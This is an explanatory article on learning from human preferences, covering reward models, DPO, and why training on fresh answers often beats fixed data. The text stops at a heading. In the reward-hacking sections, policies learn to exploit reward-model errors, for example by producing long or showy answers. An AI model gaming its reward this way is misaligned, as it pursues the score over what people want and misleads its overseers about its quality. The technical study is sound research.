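# Open problems in learning from human preferences: fixed and fresh data, joint training, richer feedback, conversations and adversarial fine-tuning

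## How does a language model learn from human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it. With language models, a person usually reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training then makes answers of that kind more probable. Developers use RLHF to turn a program that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and keeps a civil tone.

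*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of learning from human preferences to 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning a goal from comparisons between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents this way in video games and simulated robotics, and these agents performed as well as agents that had access to the true score. The method was later applied to language models. InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, set the recipe that surveys still present as standard. The language model first learns by imitation, then a separate model is trained to predict human preferences, and finally the language model is trained by reinforcement learning against that preference model.

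### From raw text to preference pairs

Before a language model learns from human preferences, it goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). A pretrained model writes fluently, but pretraining doesn't favour a helpful answer over any other plausible continuation.

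Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first correction. People, or sometimes a stronger model, write good answers to sample prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student needs to answer a professor's email about a late assignment, and the good answer is a courteous draft with an apology and a new deadline.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three limits of training a model to imitate demonstrations. Good demonstrations are expensive, a fixed set of them does not adapt when standards change, and politeness or creativity rarely has one correct answer to copy. The practical reason to learn from preferences instead is that comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

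The developer samples answers from one or more models and asks people to compare them. Each comparison yields a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the winner. Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. One participant asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. GPT-4's answer won. Some commonly used labels come from a model instead of a person. GPT-4 provided the preferences in UltraFeedback, a popular set of 64,000 prompts with four answers each, so a model trained on them learns GPT-4's estimate of what people like.

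### Turning choices into scores

A pile of choices is awkward to optimise directly, so the next step converts it into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer y a hidden score r(y), and makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

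Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. One justification for the formula is that it is exact if the labeller's impression of each answer is its true score plus independent noise that follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve).

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically build one by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with one that produces a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over the pairs, which pushes the winner's score above the loser's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so their absolute level is arbitrary. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change any predicted preference.

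The model also assumes that preferences are consistent, but a group's preferences may not be, even when each person's are. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three labellers and three answers. From best to worst, the first labeller ranks the answers 3, 1, 2; the second ranks them 2, 3, 1; and the third ranks them 1, 2, 3. Two labellers prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score.

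### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

With a reward model in hand, the developer can train the language model to score well on it. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, written π: a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reference model, π_ref, is the starting point, normally the model that came out of SFT. For each prompt, training seeks the policy that maximises

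average of r(y) under π, minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, fitted to a limited set of answers. A policy trained hard enough against the reward model finds answers that the model overrates, such as long or showy ones. This is called reward hacking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the reward model's score kept climbing as the policy moved away from the reference, while the true reward peaked and then fell. The penalty slows that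 drift but cannot correct the reward model's errors.

The objective has an exact solution, and since the rest of the theory leans on it the steps are worth seeing. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the sum over answers of π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]. Writing r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) folds the reward into the logarithm, which leaves −β times the sum of π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]. The product in that denominator does not sum to one over all answers, so divide it by its total, Z. The objective then equals β log Z, which the policy cannot affect, minus β times the KL divergence between π and

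π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π_opt, which is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The first answer keeps its weight of 0.9, because exp(0) is 1. The second gets 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so the first answer is still slightly more likely despite its lower reward. With β at 5, the second answer's probability would reach only 0.12, and with β at 0.1 it would exceed 0.999. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer, and answers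 that only a minority prefers disappear from the output.

Z sums over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a real model, and reinforcement learning approximates the solution by trial and error. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the traditional choice, samples answers from the current policy, uses a second network to estimate how much better or worse each token turned out than expected, and adjusts the probabilities in steps of limited size. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

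GRPO became well known through reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose reward comes from automatically checking a mathematical answer or a piece of code. Liu and colleagues see such checks as a complement to human preferences, since no program verifies tone or helpfulness.

### Skipping the reward model

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution above, which gives the best policy for a reward, can be rearranged to give the reward for which a policy is best. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), follows in four steps.

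1. Take logarithms of the formula for π_opt and solve for the reward: r(y) = β log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
2. Subtract the loser's reward from the winner's. Both answers respond to the same prompt and so share the same Z, and the term that nobody could compute cancels.
3. Put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula. The chance that the winner wins becomes σ(β × [log-ratio of winner − log-ratio of loser]), where an answer's log-ratio is log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)).
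4. Replace π_opt with the policy π under training, and choose π to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

The loss for one pair is then

−log σ(β × [log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser))])

The two-answer example confirms the algebra. Its log-ratios were log(0.45/0.1), about 1.51, and log(0.55/0.9), about −0.49. Their difference is 2, and multiplying it by 0.5 gives 1, the reward gap the example started with.

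Suppose that partway through training the winner has a log-ratio of +2 and the loser −1, with β at 0.1. The policy gives the winner about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gave it, and the loser about 0.37 times. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, σ(0.3) is about 0.57, and the loss is about 0.55. The loss has fallen from 0.69, its value at the start of training when the margin was zero, and can fall further.

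DPO is far simpler to run than PPO because it needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. Raheja and Pochhi estimate that PPO takes four to eight times as much compute as SFT, while DPO takes one and a half times as much. One drawback of DPO is that its loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided that the rejected answer's likelihood falls faster. For example, log-ratios of −1 for the preferred answer and −4 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.3 as +2 and −1. The lost probability moves to other outputs, and the loss does not control which ones.

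Zeng and colleagues reproduce an extreme toy case of this. The reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and never gives a third, and the only label prefers the first to the second. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty would settle on the first answer. DPO reaches its minimum loss whenever the second answer has probability zero and the first has some, so a policy can reach that minimum while giving the unseen third answer 90% of the time. The problem arises because steps 1 to 3 concern a policy that is optimal for some reward, but step 4 allows policies that are not optimal for any reward. Reward hacking can also occur without a reward model. Raheja and Pochhi cite experiments in which DPO models over-optimised in the same pattern, sometimes before one full pass through the data.

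### Six assumptions

Much of the account so far holds only under conditions that real training often breaks. There are six of them.

1. *The comparisons are a fixed set of independent samples.* A policy soon produces answers unlike those that people compared, which is one reason why fresh data tends to beat old data; and once developers collect fresh comparisons, each batch depends on the model that earlier batches shaped.
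2. *SFT and preference training are separate stages.* The reward model then learns nothing from the demonstrations, although they too are evidence of what people want.
3. *Every label is a choice between two answers.* Such a label leaves out how much better the winner was, and why.
4. *An exchange ends after one answer.* Conversations go on, and a reply that pleases at once can spoil what follows.
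5. *Labellers are honest and share one standard.* Real labellers disagree and make mistakes, and a few may lie on purpose.
6. *Nobody retrains the model afterwards.* Users fine-tune released models all the time, some of them precisely to strip out the safety behaviour.

The first assumption, that the dataset is static, is in some ways a historical accident. Kaufmann and colleagues describe RLHF as inherently interactive, with feedback collected as the policy changes, and treat the static dataset as a convention of language-model work. Theorists have adopted this convention too. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) fit their reward to a dataset "composed of independent samples" before they turn to the online case.

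It is also the assumption that recent work questions most. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) divides the whole field first by whether a model learns from its own answers or from other data. Liu and colleagues call valid statistical inference from adaptively collected comparisons "largely open". *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) addresses the first and fifth assumptions together. In its setting, data collection and policy updates depend on each other, and the preferences that the learner observes deviate from the true ones.

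Practice seems to have moved away from separate training stages before theory did. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a clear shift towards pipelines that mix the two methods in application papers from 2023 to 2025. Zeng and colleagues ask why the stages need to be separate, since both can fit a reward to human data by maximum likelihood, and propose a joint objective instead.

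The surveys agree less on open problems. Liu and colleagues close with privacy, fairness between groups, safety guarantees and the auditing of deployed models. Raheja and Pochhi focus on learning methods, listing how results scale with model and data size, feedback beyond pairs, conflicting objectives, preferences that change over time, and alignment through prompts alone. The clearest overlap is how to combine conflicting preferences. The surveys also differ on pairwise labels. Raheja and Pochhi think richer feedback may be necessary, citing a result that pairs alone cannot identify hidden types of labeller, while Liu and colleagues base their whole survey on pairs as the structure shared by training and evaluation.

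Neither closing list includes multi-turn conversations. Specialised work such as *InterMT* (2025) does cover them, and identifies problems with preferences that shift with context, the cost of collecting data, and models that earn reward on each turn while the conversation as a whole gets worse. Both lists also omit deliberately false labels and hostile retraining. The nearest entry, on preferences that change over time, is about a developer updating a model without losing what it has learned, rather than an attacker trying to undo it. These omissions probably reflect who writes surveys of preference learning, mostly statisticians and algorithm designers, more than how well anyone has solved the problems.

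## Why does training on a model's own fresh answers usually beat a fixed set of comparisons?

Preference training is offline when the dataset is complete before training starts. It is online when the model keeps generating new answers during training and a person or program keeps labelling them. Answers sampled from the current version of the model are called on-policy data. The original DPO is offline. RLHF with PPO or GRPO falls between the two, because the policy trains on its own fresh answers but the reward model that scores them was usually trained on an old, fixed set of comparisons. Much of the confusion about why online training works comes from failing to distinguish fresh answers from fresh judgements.

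### How large the difference is

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared offline, online and intermediate training in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using the DPO loss and two copies of the model. One copy generated answers and the other trained on them. Every s training steps, they copied the trained weights into the generator. Training is fully online when s is 1, offline when the generator is never updated, and semi-online in between.

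For chat, the prompts came from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair. For maths, a program checked the final result, and each pair contained a correct solution and an incorrect one.

| Generator updated | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Math500 accuracy (%) |
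|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Never (offline) | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Every 100 steps | too unstable | 58.9 |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| Every step (online) | 83.1 | 58.7 |

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of a reference model, and the win rate is corrected for length. Offline training roughly doubled the starting win rate, and online training tripled it. GRPO, which is online by design, reached 75.2 on AlpacaEval and 58.1 on Math500. The differences on Math500 are smaller. With standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points, the three runs that updated the generator are too close to tell apart, but all of them scored 3.5 to 5.2 points above the offline run.

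This result is more informative than the usual comparison, partly because the offline run also trained on the model's own answers, sampled from its starting weights. Its data therefore began on-policy and went stale only because the model changed during training. The result also covers semi-online training, which did about as well as fully online training. This suggests that the generator's weights can lag slightly behind the model's without hurting performance much, which is useful in practice because generation for the next batch of steps can then run in parallel across many machines.

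The chat results should be discounted somewhat, because Athene gives long answers higher scores and answers grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore had to choose their final models by a length-adjusted reward. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate rose from 32.0 to 62.8, a smaller but still large gain. Online training on chat alone also cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0, a loss that neither Athene nor the GPT-4 judges measured.

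### When fresh answers don't help

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that the advantage of fresh answers depends on the model. They gave each of three models two rounds of DPO. In each round, the candidate answers came either from UltraFeedback, where other models had written them, or from the model being trained. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds, so the standard of judgement did not change.

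In the first round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval from training on its own answers and 3.1 from the fixed ones. Zephyr-7B, which had been through only supervised fine-tuning, gained less from its own answers (5.6 points) than from the fixed ones (12.7). Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, lost 1.6 points from training on its own answers and gained 0.2 from the fixed ones.

The most telling result comes from Zephyr's second round of training. Zephyr had earlier done worse with its own answers than with fixed data. But after a first round on fixed data, a second round on fresh answers added 12.5 points, while a second round on fixed data added 3.0.

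Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model benefits from diverse answers because its own answers cover too little of what people (or here PairRM) might like. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it benefits from high-quality answers, and its own are the better source. On this reading, Llama-3 was in the second stage from the start, Zephyr reached it after one round of training on fixed data, and Phi-2 mostly stayed in the first.

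A stage can't predict which data will work if people can identify it only by seeing which data worked. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a separate test, which estimates whether the fixed answers or the model's own are closer to the text distribution that the preference labels imply. They also extend the experiments to Qwen and Pythia models. The evidence that fresh answers can make a model worse is weaker. Phi-2 started at a win rate of 5.8%, which never changed by more than two percentage points in a round, and a second round of training on its own answers recovered most of the loss from the first.

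The early-stage problem is that a model cannot get a label for an answer it never gives. *Large Language Model Post-Training* notes that online preference training exposes ranking errors that fixed comparisons miss, but is still limited by what the model itself produces. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) gives an example from grade-school maths. At 0.5 billion parameters, an online method related to GRPO scored 32.5%, slightly below the best offline methods, and used 46 times as much compute. At 1.5 billion it scored 58.0%, against 54.4% for SFT, the largest gain of any method at that size. The proposed explanation is that the larger model finds enough correct solutions to learn from. The gains did not carry over to general reasoning, where the spread between methods was under half a point, compared with 19.3 points on the maths test.

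Training on fresh answers can also fail because of the scorer. In *CroCo* (2026), which tunes models across languages on their own outputs, offline DPO rose about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there, while online DPO never moved more than 0.2 from it. The suggested cause is reward hacking: online training keeps optimizing against live scores from an external reward model, whereas offline training uses the scores once. Online training with an external reward model doesn't always fail, since Lanchantin and colleagues got their biggest gains that way. The outcome probably depends on how reliable the scorer is on the answers that training steers the model towards.

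### Rare answers and coverage

The best-developed theory of the gap concerns coverage, which is how well the policy that generated the data samples the answers the desired policy would give. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a probability of 0.001 under the starting model. A dataset of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 answers, so the best one appears about twice on average and has a 14% chance of never appearing. If training raises its probability to 0.05, the next 1,000 pairs contain it about 100 times. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of appearances, so the second dataset estimates that answer's quality about seven times more precisely.

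Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), where the reference model also generates the data. If the desired policy gives the earlier example answer half the time, that answer's ratio is 500. They prove that DPO needs *global* coverage to guarantee finding the best policy. This means the ratio must stay below some limit for every answer and every policy that training could produce, including terrible policies. Online RLHF needs only *local* coverage, where the limit applies only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

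Training on fresh answers usually works better because of the KL penalty, which is an average over the policy's own answers and can only be estimated from samples of them. PPO draws these samples throughout training, so it penalises a policy that drifts towards strange answers. DPO uses only the answers in its dataset. In the toy case from the previous section, it could therefore favour an answer that the reference model never gives, because its loss doesn't measure the resulting infinite KL divergence. Earlier constructions of this failure assumed labellers who always make the same choice. Song and colleagues show that DPO can also fail when preferences are noisy and rewards bounded, as in real data.

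Local coverage is still a substantial assumption, because a small KL divergence doesn't rule out a large ratio. If a policy gives some answer with probability 0.01 and the reference model gives it with probability one in a million, the ratio is 10,000, but the answer adds only 0.01 × log(10,000), or about 0.09, to the divergence. A reward model that had never seen the answer could be badly wrong about it, and the KL penalty would do little to discourage the policy from giving it.

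Song and colleagues used the analysis to design hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It applies the DPO loss to the old labelled pairs, and samples unlabelled answers from the current policy to estimate and penalise the KL divergence from the reference model. In summarising Reddit posts, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO, with GPT-4 as judge, and stayed closer to the reference model. It also did better on general chat benchmarks.

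Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that some of DPO's failures come from its loss, so better data would not fix them. Suppose the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Every DPO margin is zero at the reference model, and for almost any set of labels, moving the margins away from zero can lower the loss. Training therefore changes the model even on prompts where it was already ideal. This complicates comparisons between DPO and PPO, which differ in both loss and data, but it cannot explain the gap Lanchantin and colleagues found, because they used the DPO loss at every level of data freshness.

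### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

In two-stage RLHF, people add nothing after they have labelled the reward model's comparisons. Under the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, passing data through a model cannot create information that the data lacked. Coverage does not fully explain why training a reward model and using it to score fresh answers should still help.

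Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, first prove that training on fresh answers has no advantage under ideal conditions. DPO and RLHF both search for the reward that makes the observed labels most probable. DPO searches over policies, each of which implies a reward, while RLHF finds the reward first and then finds the best policy for it. If both search exactly the same set of reward functions, they find the same reward and therefore the same policy. The result requires perfect optimisation and a policy class that contains the solution, but it holds for any number of comparisons and any level of coverage.

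They then tested this on the same Reddit summarisation task with Pythia, a family of small open models for research. The offline and online arms both used the DPO loss, the same settings and the same starting point. The reward model began from the same SFT model as the policy and was trained on the same pairs, differing only by one added layer. For the online arm, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and used the top and bottom summaries as a new pair. Online training still beat offline training by 10 to 12 points of win rate as they varied the amount of preference data. A round of online training improved even a model that had already been through offline DPO on the same labels.

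Swamy and colleagues went through five explanations for this and found each one wanting:

1. *Fresh answers are intrinsically more useful.* The reward model's labels for them carry no new information about human preferences, so it is unclear how they would help.
2. *Offline methods fail to stay near the reference model.* This is the coverage argument. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it, and here both arms had the same regularisation.
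3. *Online training is an easier optimisation problem.* Both arms used the same optimiser. Redundant extra data might still have made the search easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online arm hardly changed the win rate.
4. *Reward models make better use of varied data.* When all the training summaries came from a single model, online training still improved on a DPO-trained policy.
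5. *Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers.* They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar ones, and that is what needs explaining.

One result from the fourth experiment weakens the case against the first explanation. When all the summaries were sampled from the SFT model, online training that started from that model only matched offline DPO. The offline data was already on-policy at the start, and online training had no advantage until the policy had moved away from the SFT model. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since online training was then just relabelling similar summaries with a less accurate judge. Still, the result suggests that the source of the answers explains some of the original gap.

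One proposed explanation is that checking an answer can be simpler than producing one. Recognising a valid route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing walls, while producing one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. If good summaries are like this, a simple reward function may describe them even though the policy that writes them is complicated, and neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. Two-stage training first finds a simple reward and then searches only among policies that are optimal for rewards of that kind, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

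This is consistent with the proof of equivalence, because converting between a reward and its policy is easy in only one direction. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy scores each possible next token. The correct score for a token is the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over every completion that could follow it. DPO learns these token scores, so it has to learn the harder of the two, even though in principle they contain the same information.

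If this account is right, the gap should vanish wherever judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and online training added only about one point. They also replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Computing that score requires the human summary, and a model that knew the human summary could copy it. Online training added nothing there, although a second pass of offline DPO gave a slight gain, so the model could still improve. They also found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's size.

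That is decent evidence for summarisation with small models, but both tests changed more than one thing at once, and neither measured "simpler" directly.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, reach a similar view through a different experiment. They used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and treated a larger model's preferences as the true ones, so they could check every estimate against a known answer. A separate preference model, trained on the same data and from the same starting point as DPO, estimated preference probabilities more accurately than the one implicit in the DPO policy, and was also better at judging newly generated answers.

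Their method, DP3O, aims to get the benefit of fresh answers without generating any. It trains a separate preference model on the fixed pairs and uses that model's probabilities to soften the labels, so that DPO learns that one answer wins, say, 60% of the time instead of always. DP3O performed about as well as an iterative version of DPO that generates new answers in rounds, and took about 42% less training time. If this result holds more widely, a fair share of the benefit people credit to fresh answers comes from having a separate preference model.

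### How each round improves the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study a different situation, in which every round adds information about preferences. In their theory, each round samples new pairs from the current policy, obtains new labels that follow the true preferences, and updates the policy with the DPO loss. They assume the Bradley–Terry model and a simple class of policies, in which an answer's log-probability relative to the starting model is a weighted sum of known features.

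The mechanism is the same as in the rare-answer example. The error after each round depends on the number of labels and on how well the sampling policy covers the target. A better policy is closer to the target and covers it better, so the next batch is more informative and reduces the error again. If each batch is large enough, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a minimum set by the batch size.

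Let C be the cost of poor coverage at the start (higher is worse), R a limit on how far the target can lie from the starting model, and ε the error that the developer will accept. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the numbers of labels are

offline, at least: C / ε²

on-policy, enough: the larger of R² / ε² and C × log(R / ε)

The first line is a lower bound, so in the worst case no offline method can do better with pairs from the starting model. With C at 10,000, R at 5 and ε at 0.1, offline learning needs a million labels and on-policy learning needs about 39,000. Poor coverage means that offline learning needs extra labels for every gain in precision, while on-policy learning needs them mostly at the beginning.

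The starting model's coverage still matters at first, however. The guarantee applies only once a single batch is larger than roughly C, so a model that almost never gives good answers gets little from its first rounds. The lower bound for fixed data applies to pairs sampled from the starting model. If another model wrote the answers, that model's coverage matters instead. A varied set of answers from stronger models, like the one used to train Zephyr, could therefore easily beat a weak model's early answers, and the theorems here don't rule this out.

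In experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Kim and colleagues raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 32.0 to 41.3 with three passes over a fixed dataset, and to 45.4 with three on-policy rounds. After the first round, the on-policy model had reached only 39.8, still below the 41.3 from fixed data. The final advantage of about four points is far smaller than the thirty that Lanchantin and colleagues report for a similar model. The size of the gap clearly varies between training setups, and these two studies differ in prompts, reward models and length of training.

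Nobody seems to have a general rule yet for which reference model the KL penalty should use over repeated rounds. Kim and colleagues point out that resetting it to the latest policy after each round compounds the effect, so K rounds with the same reward multiply the starting probabilities by exp(K × r/β). In the two-answer example from the previous section, one round with β at 0.5 gave the better answer a probability of 0.45. Five rounds with a moving reference would give it 0.9996. One existing method that resets the reference this way peaked in its third round and then declined. However, Lanchantin and colleagues found that on maths a fixed reference made answers more likely to collapse to very short ones.

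### Old judgements and new ones

These accounts mostly explain different experiments, so they conflict less than they appear to. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained only on the old comparisons labels the fresh answers, so any advantage must come from using the same information better. Kim and colleagues' theory assumes that each fresh answer gets a new and accurate label, so the advantage includes learning things that the old data never contained. When the source of labels is imperfect, their method converges on that source's preferences, including its errors.

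Most of the main experiments are closer to Kim and colleagues' setting than they appear. Lanchantin and colleagues scored answers with Athene, a reward model that other people had trained on other data. Each fresh answer therefore gave new information about how Athene scores answers, even though no human was involved. The offline run also got its labels from Athene and still finished 30 points behind, so Zhang and colleagues' explanation cannot account for that gap either. Sun and colleagues likewise used PairRM for both kinds of answer. Even Kim and colleagues' own language-model experiments use reward models in place of people.

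There is good evidence that a separate judge helps when there is no new information, and that sampling from an improving policy helps when the judge can keep giving judgements. There is little evidence on the case that matters most for learning what *people* want, where people give fresh judgements every round. A developer who scores fresh answers with an old reward model should not expect Kim and colleagues' label savings, because that model adds no new human judgements.

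### Mixing old and new data

Sampling answers takes computing time, while labelling them takes people's time, and hybrid methods differ in which they save. HyPO and a successor, online ComPO, sample new answers but need no new labels, so they can't learn preferences that the old pairs don't contain. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, designed ComPO for pairs whose two answers are almost equally likely under the model, because the DPO loss can make both answers in such pairs less likely. ComPO makes small random changes to the model's weights, checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. The online version also uses unlabelled samples from the current policy to estimate the KL divergence and adjust the step size. It improved on existing direct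 methods across Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collect new labels but try to need fewer of them. Their method works quite differently from HyPO, despite the similar name. Each update combines the new comparisons with a sample of old ones and adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar answers. If a problem has d features and the old data covers h of them poorly, the error after T new labels is at most on the order of √(d × h / T). The worst-case error for purely offline or purely online learning is at least on the order of √(d² / T).

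For example, if there are 100 features and the old comparisons cover 80 of them well, h is 20, and reaching a given error takes about a fifth as many new labels. The old data doesn't have to include good answers, since comparisons between mediocre ones can also reveal which features people care about. However, the formula for the hybrid method leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so the real saving could be much smaller. The only experiment is a simulation with 500 possible answers and 500 old pairs, in which the hybrid method did better than its offline and online competitors at the same total number of labels. Because the simulation matches the theory's assumptions, it is weak evidence about language models.

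Kim and colleagues propose a different mixture. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and half from a fixed distribution that they design in advance so that no combination of features stays uncertain. With this mixture, two rounds are enough, and the number of labels no longer depends on how well the starting model covers good answers. Computing the fixed distribution means solving an optimisation problem for every prompt over all its possible answers, which is infeasible for open-ended text, and their language-model experiments test other methods. They also suggest a labelling schedule that is easier to adopt. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the best use of a labelling budget is a large batch at the start, when coverage is poor, smaller ones in the middle, and a large one at the end for precision.

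It is unclear whether any of this changes with scale. The 2026 comparisons still use small models. Kim and colleagues stop at 8 billion parameters, and *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* tests models of up to 7 billion, where an offline method called SimPO gave the most accuracy for the compute it used. The advantage of fresh answers could grow or shrink in larger models. Stronger models start with better coverage, which should make their own answers useful sooner but also leaves less for later rounds to improve. Swamy and colleagues predict a wider gap on tasks that need long-range planning, such as extended conversations and work by software agents, because writing a good plan gets harder faster than recognising one. A proper test would vary the age of the answers and the age of the judgements separately, on one large model, with people supplying the new labels.

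## What can be proved when each round of data depends on the rounds before?

Comparisons that people make during training are not independent, even if every labeller judges honestly, because earlier labels affect the model that writes the next answers. Most standard results on the Bradley–Terry model assume independence. Some still hold without it but are harder to prove. Others fail, including the guarantee that a sample average is unbiased.

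### A fair contest that looks unfair

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of winning each comparison with a rival. A system compares the two once, and compares them again only if the answer wins. Half the time the answer loses the first comparison, and its estimated win rate is 0. If it wins, the second comparison brings the estimate to 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, which averages 0.75. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is below the true rate of 0.5 even though every label was fair.

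When earlier results decide which option is sampled next, an option with lucky early results gets more data, which corrects its estimate, but one with unlucky early results stops being sampled, so its estimate stays too low. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that, under two conditions, the estimate of every option is too low on average, including that of the best one. The first condition is that better results never make an option less likely to be chosen next. The second is that when the system passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. Many common sampling rules meet both conditions.

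In their simulations, a greedy rule that always sampled the option with the highest average left a lasting bias even in the estimate for the best option, because some runs got stuck on a worse one. A rule that favoured rarely tried options soon removed that bias, but not the bias in the estimates for the other options.

A language model could stop producing a good kind of answer after that kind loses its first few comparisons, and nobody would find the mistake. The theorem doesn't apply exactly, because it concerns separate averages. A reward model generalises between answers, so comparisons of other answers can still correct the score of the kind that lost.

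### What replaces independence

A martingale is a running total whose expected next change is zero, whatever has happened so far, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. In the example, the number of wins minus half the number of comparisons is a martingale. It ends at −0.5 after an immediate loss (probability 1/2), at 0 after a win and a loss (1/4), and at +1 after two wins (1/4), so its average final value is zero. The stopping rule biases the win rate because it changes the number of comparisons the wins are divided by, but it cannot bias this total.

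The same reasoning applies to preference training. Past labels affect which pair people see, but once the pair is fixed, its label differs from the true win probability by an amount that averages to zero. These deviations are uncorrelated, so their total typically grows with the square root of the number of labels, as it would with independent data. After 10,000 comparisons, the number of wins is typically within about 50 of the sum of the true win probabilities, however the system used past results to choose the pairs.

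A bound on the reward model's error also requires enough information about every feature that affects the reward. A learner can't infer the value of politeness from a thousand comparisons between equally polite answers. If information about every feature grows in proportion to the number of labels t, while the noise grows like √t, the error shrinks like 1/√t. Such an error bound then gives a bound on regret, the reward the learner loses by not choosing the best option from the start.

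### Confidence intervals need more

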